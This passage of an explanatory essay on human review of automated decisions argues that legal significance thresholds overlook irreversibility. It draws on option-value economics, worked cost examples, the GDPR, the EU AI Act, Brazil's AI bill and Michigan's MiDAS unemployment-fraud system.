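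Her deportation was on hold throughout the appeal, which may have protected her more than any of the five factors did. If Canada had deported her in June 1994, as the authorities planned, winning in 1999 could have let her return, but it could not have restored the five years her children would have spent without her.

### The value of waiting

Economists reached a similar conclusion by asking what a decision-maker gives up by acting too early. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if preserved. Someone who leaves the area alone this year can still develop it next year, after learning more, but development can't be undone. Losing that choice is a reason against developing now, even for a person who doesn't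 mind risk. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value".

Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. He showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible actions too often, because an average leaves out the chance to learn something and change course.

The van in the table illustrates this. Suppose 90% of the vans that look abandoned really are. Scrapping an abandoned van earns the city 200 euros, but scrapping one that somebody still owns costs it 1,000. Scrapping immediately therefore earns an average of 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 80 euros per van. If the city instead stores every van for a month, at 30 euros each, and every owner comes forward in that time, it scraps only the abandoned ones and earns an average of 0.9 × 200 − 30 = 150 euros, which is 70 euros more than if it hadn't waited.

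This result requires both irreversibility and learning. If the city could rebuild a scrapped van free of charge, it would earn 180 euros by scrapping everything immediately, and storage would be a waste. If no owner ever came forward during the month, the city would learn nothing from storage, and its average earnings would fall from 80 to 50 euros. Delaying an irreversible step for human review therefore adds option value only if the reviewer can find out something that might change the decision.

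Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend the same afternoon working. A law that required a human decision before any irreversible effect would therefore require one for nearly everything, even a form that takes ten minutes too long to fill in, because the lost time can't be restored.

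The distinction is still useful, but the objection is right about the word "irreversible", so irreversibility cannot be the only test. A law also needs some measure of how much the lost thing matters. Sunstein kept two meanings of the term. One is option value, and the other covers losses that differ in kind from money, such as the extinction of a species, which a payment doesn't really replace. These correspond roughly to restoration and compensation. Scrapping a van and missing a wedding both close off an option, but the van's owner can accept a similar van, while no payment replaces the wedding.

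Precautions can also use up money and time that nobody gets back, such as 30 euros for storage or the ten minutes an official spends on a file. In practice, whoever decides has to compare what each choice makes impossible, much as EU judges are supposed to do when they weigh the two sides' interests.

### Reviewing everything first or only the appeals

A numerical example shows how reversibility affects timing. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. Each wrong decision costs the person affected 1,000 euros. Each human review costs 20 euros, and reviewers catch half of the errors in the decisions they review.

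Having a human review all 1,000 decisions before they take effect costs 20,000 euros. The reviews catch 25 errors and prevent losses of 25,000 euros, for a net benefit of 5,000 euros.

Now suppose the decisions take effect immediately and 100 people appeal, including all 50 who received a wrong decision. The reviews cost only 2,000 euros and again catch 25 errors. If a correction restores 90% of the loss, the net benefit is 22,500 − 2,000 = 20,500 euros. If it restores nothing, the reviews produce a net loss of 2,000 euros.

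Each mistake does 1,000 euros of harm in both versions. The better time for review changes only because a correction can restore a different share of that harm. On these figures, prior review is better when the share is below 28%, and reviewing appeals is better when it is higher.

Severity still matters, as other figures show:

| Loss per wrong decision | Share a correction restores | Net benefit of reviewing everything first | Net benefit of reviewing appeals |
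|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 90% | €5,000 | €20,500 |
| €1,000 | 0% | €5,000 | −€2,000 |
| €10,000 | 90% | €230,000 | €223,000 |
| €500 | 0% | −€7,500 | −€2,000 |

When a mistake costs 10,000 euros, prior review is slightly better than later review, even though a later correction restores 90% of the loss, because the remaining 10% is 1,000 euros per person. When a mistake costs 500 euros and nothing can be restored, neither kind of review pays for itself. This illustrates Sunstein's point that a loss can be completely irreversible and still too small to justify a review.

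The example assumes that everyone with a wrong decision appeals, which favors appeals in the comparison. If only a quarter of them do, and the number of appeals stays at 100, the benefit of appeals at 90% restoration falls from 20,500 to 3,625 euros, which is less than the benefit of prior review. But people who appeal often bring new evidence, so a reviewer may catch more than half of the errors in their cases.

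A third arrangement is to put a decision on hold when somebody contests it, as *Goldberg v. Kelly* in effect required for welfare. The 100 reviews again cost 2,000 euros, but each mistake they find is now corrected before it does any damage. The net benefit is 23,000 euros minus the cost of delaying the decisions that turn out to be right, regardless of how much of the loss could have been restored later.

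Powell's worry about disability benefits applies here. If payments continue during an appeal, nearly everyone has a reason to appeal, and handling 1,000 appeals costs as much as reviewing every decision first. Suspending a decision during an appeal also protects only people who already have what the decision would take away. It can keep a family in its home or a mother in the country, but suspending a visa refusal doesn't allow the applicant to travel to a wedding on Saturday.

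## Do the tests catch effects that cannot be undone?

Suppose a tax office's software wrongly sends a woman a bill for 20,000 euros, due in two months. That week, an embassy's software wrongly refuses her brother a visa to attend their father's funeral that Friday. Employees find both mistakes ten days later. They cancel the bill before she has paid anything, but her brother has missed the funeral.

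An automated tax bill and an automated visa refusal both have legal effects, so both meet the severity threshold in Article 22 of the GDPR. If a law authorises the automation, a human may not look at either until somebody asks. A wrong tax bill can still be corrected then, but a wrong visa refusal may already have caused harm that cannot be undone.

The argument behind this example has three premises:

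1. A human decision in advance matters most where a later review cannot repair a mistake.
2. Significance tests chiefly measure how large an effect is.
3. Some large effects can be undone, and some effects that look small cannot.

If all three are true, a law that relies on a significance test alone assigns human reviewers to some of the wrong decisions. Suppose a government has enough staff to check 100 automated decisions a week before they take effect. It has 100 large tax bills and 100 visa refusals for people who want to attend a wedding or funeral in the next few days, and five decisions in each group are wrong. If it ranks decisions by the size of their effects, it checks the tax bills and stops at most five wrong ones, which it could have cancelled later. The five people wrongly refused visas miss the wedding or funeral.

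### Dignity and accountability

People may want a human to decide for reasons other than correcting mistakes. A man accused of benefit fraud by software may feel wronged even if the agency withdraws the accusation the next morning, because nobody considered his case first. *The right to human decision*, a paper on proposals for such a right around the world, distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human, a right to opt out of machine decisions, and a right to exclude machines from some decisions entirely. The right to contest fits the aim of correcting mistakes, but the right to exclude machines is harder to explain unless human judgement has some value beyond its accuracy.

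That is a good reason to doubt that only reversibility matters, but the first premise isn't that strong. Dignity doesn't justify the significance test either, because, like reversibility, it doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Fining someone 30 euros for fare dodging accuses them of dishonesty, but refusing a company a 50,000-euro loan usually doesn't. A lawmaker who cares about dignity might require a human to make any such accusation, whatever the amount.

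The objection that somebody must be answerable for each decision, even one that the organisation can easily reverse, is weaker. Requiring a person to sign each decision can obscure who is responsible. Green (2022) argues that policies requiring human oversight let agencies and the companies that supply them "shirk accountability for algorithmic harms". The blame falls on the employee who had two minutes for the file instead of the manager who bought the software. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned human oversight works. A democratic body would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. If he is right, accountability depends more on who approved the system than on whether a person signed each refusal.

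### Permanence, reversibility and Article 7(2)

Some severity thresholds mention lasting effects, which seems to contradict the second premise. The European data protection authorities' guidelines list a "prolonged or permanent impact" among the things that can make a decision significant. But permanent is not the same as irreversible, and a decision that qualifies for this reason requires the same human role as any other significant decision. Canada's directive comes closer to testing for irreversibility because its questionnaire includes a question about whether effects are reversible, but the answer probably changes the score by only a few points out of 169.

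The EU's AI Act has the most explicit wording on reversibility. Article 7 allows the European Commission to add uses of AI to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, if they fall within an area already on the list and are at least as risky as the uses already there. When it assesses the risk, the Commission must consider the extent to which an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", taking into account the technical means of correcting or reversing it (Article 7(2)(i)).

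The Commission must also consider how far people depend on the outcome, for instance because they cannot realistically opt out, and whether they are vulnerable because of their age or their economic or social circumstances. It must consider whether EU law already offers effective redress, but it may not count claims for damages. That exclusion makes sense if the aim is to restore what people lost rather than compensate them for it.

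This doesn't disprove the second premise, because the criterion only guides the Commission in changing the list. It doesn't determine when a human has to approve a decision. Suppose that housing fits one of the listed areas and the Commission considers adding software that landlords use to choose tenants. It notes that a rejected family cannot get the flat once somebody else has moved in, and it adds the software. The developer then has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight in proportion to the risk. But nobody has to approve each rejection before the landlord sends it, and the two-person rule in Article 14(5) covers only remote biometric identification.

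The reversibility criterion may not distinguish much between the outcomes it is meant to assess. Under point (i), an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission applies the criterion only when assessing a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so nearly every outcome it examines counts as not easily reversible, whether a clerk could correct it in an afternoon or nobody could ever correct it. Perhaps the drafters wanted to stop companies from arguing that a violated right is harmless because they can fix it later. That aim is sensible, but the rule removes most of the information the criterion could provide about reversibility.

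Article 7 is due to apply to this list from December 2027. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the article's wording.

### Small losses that last

One could dispute the third premise by questioning what "significant" means. Perhaps a loss that can never be made good is significant for that reason alone, in which case every irreversible effect would meet a significance test.

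Not every irreversible loss can count as significant, because a human would then have to approve almost everything, as Sunstein's objection implies. If only the irreversible losses that matter count, someone still has to judge how much a loss matters, which is a separate question from whether it can be undone.

Even if every irreversible loss worth worrying about crosses the threshold, the test still groups these losses with large ones that an employee can reverse in a week. The tax bill and the funeral visa are both above the GDPR's threshold, and the law gives them the same review.

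The objection is partly right, because missing a father's funeral is a serious loss to the son. It looks small only to the embassy, where the refused application for a five-day visit is one among thousands.

### What the software doesn't know

The most serious practical objection to a reversibility test is that organisations may lack the information to apply it, in which case it would protect nobody. An organisation has the size of a typical loss in its own files, but whether the loss can be reversed often depends on the person's savings, on dates and on other people. The embassy may not know that there is a funeral. A benefits agency knows how much it pays a claimant each month, but not that she is already behind with her rent and that her landlord has lost patience.

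A significance test has a similar problem, as in the example of the loan advertisement that ruins only a few of its readers. Some of the missing facts are easy to get. An embassy knows how long its reviews take, and it can ask for the date of travel. If a review takes 15 days and the applicant has to travel in six, a wrong refusal will be irreversible for her purposes, and the software can calculate this without data on why she is travelling.

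Applicants would exaggerate. Suppose 1,000 people apply in a month and the software would refuse 200 of them. The form has a box for people who must travel by a fixed date, and 300 applicants tick it although only 50 have such a deadline. If the software refuses the same share of every group, an officer has to check 60 refusals before the embassy sends them. If everyone answered honestly, the officer would check only ten, but 60 is still far fewer than all 200.

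Some people won't use a box on a form to tell an embassy about a death in the family, and data protection law discourages organisations from collecting private details they might not need. Someone whose benefits are about to stop isn't filling in a form, but the agency could tell her about the suspension two weeks ahead, so that she can reply that she would lose her flat. That works only if the notice reaches her and she understands it.

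Lawmakers could also set a rule for a whole class of cases, without examining individual circumstances. *Goldberg v. Kelly* did roughly this for welfare by requiring a hearing before payments stop, on the grounds that people who live on them usually have nothing else. Some recipients have a relative who will pay the rent, so they get a hearing earlier than they need it. This costs the government some money, but a family that needs an early hearing and doesn't get one can lose its home.

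### Five cases

The table shows how the main laws apply to five wrong decisions. It assumes that software decides alone, that each law is fully in effect, and that only the face match involves sensitive data. The benefits agency and the visa office belong to national governments. "UK" stands for the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

| Wrong decision | Triggered? | Human before | Human after |
|---|---|---|---|
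| A lender refuses a loan of 600 euros | GDPR, California and Colorado: yes. UK: probably | California, if the lender offers an opt-out | GDPR (contract exception) and UK, on request; California, if the lender offers appeals instead; Colorado, if commercially reasonable |
| An agency suspends a benefit for a month, and the claimant is evicted | GDPR and UK: yes. Canada: only at level III or IV | Canada, if triggered; GDPR, if no exception applies | GDPR, on request, if a law authorises automation; UK, on request |
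| A platform permanently bans a self-employed driver | Platform Work Directive, GDPR, UK and California: yes. Colorado: no | Platform Work Directive; California, if the platform offers an opt-out | GDPR (contract exception) and UK, on request; California, if the platform offers appeals instead |
| An embassy refuses a visa for a funeral | GDPR and UK: yes. Canada: only at level III or IV | Canada, if triggered; GDPR, if no exception applies | GDPR, on request, if a law authorises automation; UK, on request |
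| Police arrest a man on a false face match | AI Act, Law Enforcement Directive and UK: yes | AI Act: two people, or at least one if a national law lifts the two-person check | Law Enforcement Directive, if a law authorises automation; UK, on request or automatically |

Each case falls under at least one of these laws, so the thresholds do not entirely overlook irreversible effects. The GDPR's test covers the funeral visa as clearly as the loan. Canada's directive is most likely to miss a case, because a visa system can easily stay at level II, where software may refuse an application on its own.

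In the first four cases, the law firmly requires a human to decide beforehand only for the banned driver, whose account the platform can easily restore. His lost earnings can also be repaid, though he may have sold his car by then. The man who needs to reach a funeral generally gets a human review only if he asks for one, and it may not finish in time.

An agency could truthfully describe a one-month benefit suspension as brief and reversible, since it can transfer the missed payment in a minute. If the recipient is evicted as a result, the eviction is neither brief nor reversible, but it may never appear in the agency's records because the landlord carries it out.

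The arrest has the strongest formal protection, because EU law requires at least one person to be involved before it happens. But the officer who compares two photographs may repeat the software's mistake, and a later ruling cannot undo an innocent man's detention.

### Michigan's MiDAS system

In October 2013, the US state of Michigan began using software to decide unemployment insurance fraud cases. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 its Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency hired contractors to build the software,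 called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS.

A state report described MiDAS as designed to operate "without human intervention", according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). MiDAS approved people's benefits, paid them, then reversed the approvals and demanded the money back. It also searched six years of older claims, including those from the recession, when claims were unusually high. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that many of the accused faced penalties of 400%, the highest in the country. With that penalty, a person told to repay $2,000 in benefits owed $10,000 in total. The agency collected by taking money from wages and seizing income tax refunds.

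Almost all of the fraud accusations that MiDAS made on its own were false. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the system had flagged 53,633 cases by August 2015, and the state re-examined 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud. The rate describes accusations that no human had reviewed, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* makes clear, and doesn't measure how well the system handled the claims it did not flag.

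The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports "some level of staff involvement" in roughly 28,000 of the other cases. The agency had to review those again too, so it evidently did not trust that its staff had caught the mistakes.

People could appeal, and those who did usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit in which only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency did not give the accused enough notice to appeal in time, so the right to a later review helped them very little.

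In August 2015, the agency stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases and gave them to trained staff. In early 2017, it settled a federal lawsuit brought by a trade union, a legal centre and several of the accused. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the agreement ensured that claimants would hear about an accusation and have time to respond (Michigan Public, *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*, 2017).

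Repaying people took much longer than accusing them. In August 2017 the agency announced refunds of $20.8 million after reviewing 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the review reversed 85% of the accusations. Someone whom MiDAS accused in its first month could have waited almost four years for a refund.

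Refunds did not cover the damage that the missing money had caused. Three of the accused had filed a class action over that damage in 2015, which became the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). A lower court had dismissed the case. The Supreme Court revived it by four votes to three, holding for the first time that people can claim damages when the state violates their right to due process and the law offers no other remedy, as Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports.

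The state then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Carr puts the number of people covered at about 3,000, an average of about $6,700 each before legal fees. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) limits the money to people from whom the agency first collected on or after 9 March 2015. A man whose wages the agency first took in February 2015 could get those wages back, but he could not get a share of the settlement for the car he had lost.

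Money could not restore everything, even for those who qualified. Carr describes people who lost their homes to foreclosure and their vehicles to repossession, went bankrupt, or could no longer get a mortgage or sign a lease. Some were still failing credit checks in 2024. She does not say how many homes were lost, so the case shows what kinds of irreversible harm followed but not how common each was. Attorney General Dana Nessel acknowledged in January 2023 that the settlement "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval*.

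A significance test would have covered MiDAS, because stopping a benefit and imposing a penalty both change someone's legal position. But under a rule like the GDPR's, with a law authorising the automation, the accused would have had a right to human intervention only if they requested it, and many did not know in time that there was anything to contest.

A human check before the agency took any money would have prevented much more. MiDAS flagged roughly 2,400 cases a month. At half an hour per case, checking them would have required about eight full-time staff, a small expense compared with the system's $47 million cost. Even reviewers who missed half of the mistakes would have stopped around 10,000 of the false accusations that the state later found in its first review.

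Most of the irreversible damage in Carr's account came from stopping benefits and taking wages, so those steps most needed a person's approval. The accusation did not have to be checked first, because an agency can withdraw a letter, and the claimant may respond with a payslip that the computer lacked. But an accusation of fraud insults an honest person, so dignity is a reason to require human review even earlier.

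### Rules that ask about reversal

Several proposals would make reversibility an explicit criterion, though they attach different consequences to it.

The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), a draft that legislatures could adopt for public authorities, is the most cautious. It includes a sample question, modelled on Canada's, that gives no points if a decision's impact is easily reversible, one if it is likely to be reversible, two if it is difficult to reverse, and "3 or higher" if it is irreversible. The words "or higher" let a legislature give irreversibility enough weight to affect the result. The *Model Rules* leave the final weights open on the ground that setting them is partly a political task.

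The same draft shows how easily a total score can hide the fact that a system's effects are irreversible. In its examples, an authority may deduct ten points if another authority has already assessed the same system, which would more than cancel the three points for irreversible effects. The total also determines only whether the authority must carry out an impact assessment and how thorough it must be. An authority that completes the assessment may still let software make irreversible decisions.

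UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, went further in its 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It recommends that a human make the final determination when the effects of a decision would be "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or when lives are at stake. This ties the human role directly to reversibility, without an intermediate score. But the recommendation is not binding, and it covers decisions that "are understood to have" such an impact without specifying whose understanding counts. The Michigan agency might have understood its decisions as demands for money rather than as decisions with irreversible effects.

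The digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital thought UNESCO's language on human oversight was too weak. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI*, it argues for human determination and oversight wherever AI might produce legal effects or have serious implications for human rights. This is close to a significance test, and it has the advantage of covering serious decisions that an agency could reverse but might never reverse. However, it would also require human involvement in every 30-euro fine, and it would not tell an understaffed office which files to read first.

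A Brazilian bill combines the two approaches. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in 2023, and the original text, Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, has two separate rules:

- Under Article 10, a person can request human intervention or review if a decision has relevant legal effects or significantly affects their interests. If that is demonstrably impossible, the operator must find another effective way to re-examine the decision and must repair any damage.
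- Under Article 11, if the impact is irreversible or difficult to reverse, or could endanger someone's life or physical integrity, humans must be significantly involved in the process and make the final decision.

Article 11 requires human involvement even if nobody requests it. It also covers predictions and recommendations, so an agency could not avoid it by having an employee sign whatever the software suggests.

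Of the five cases, the bill would probably leave the small loan and the platform ban to review on request. It would require a human to decide on the funeral visa if the embassy knew about the funeral. For live face recognition by the police in public places, a separate article requires a future law to make the responsible official review the match before acting against the person. The benefit suspension remains difficult to classify because Article 10 applies if "impact" means only the missing payment, but Article 11 applies if it includes the eviction.

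Article 11's main weakness is that it sets no minimum size for the impact. Read literally, it would require a human decision before a ticket system turns away a concertgoer. A court might avoid that result by requiring the impact to matter, but it would be better if the article itself required a human to decide in advance only when an effect is both significant and hard to reverse. The operator would also be the first to judge whether an impact is hard to reverse, just as a bank is the first to judge whether its refusals are significant.

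Brazil has not yet tested any of this. In December 2024 the Senate approved a revised text that may treat these articles differently. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023), which had not voted on it by late May 2026, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026).
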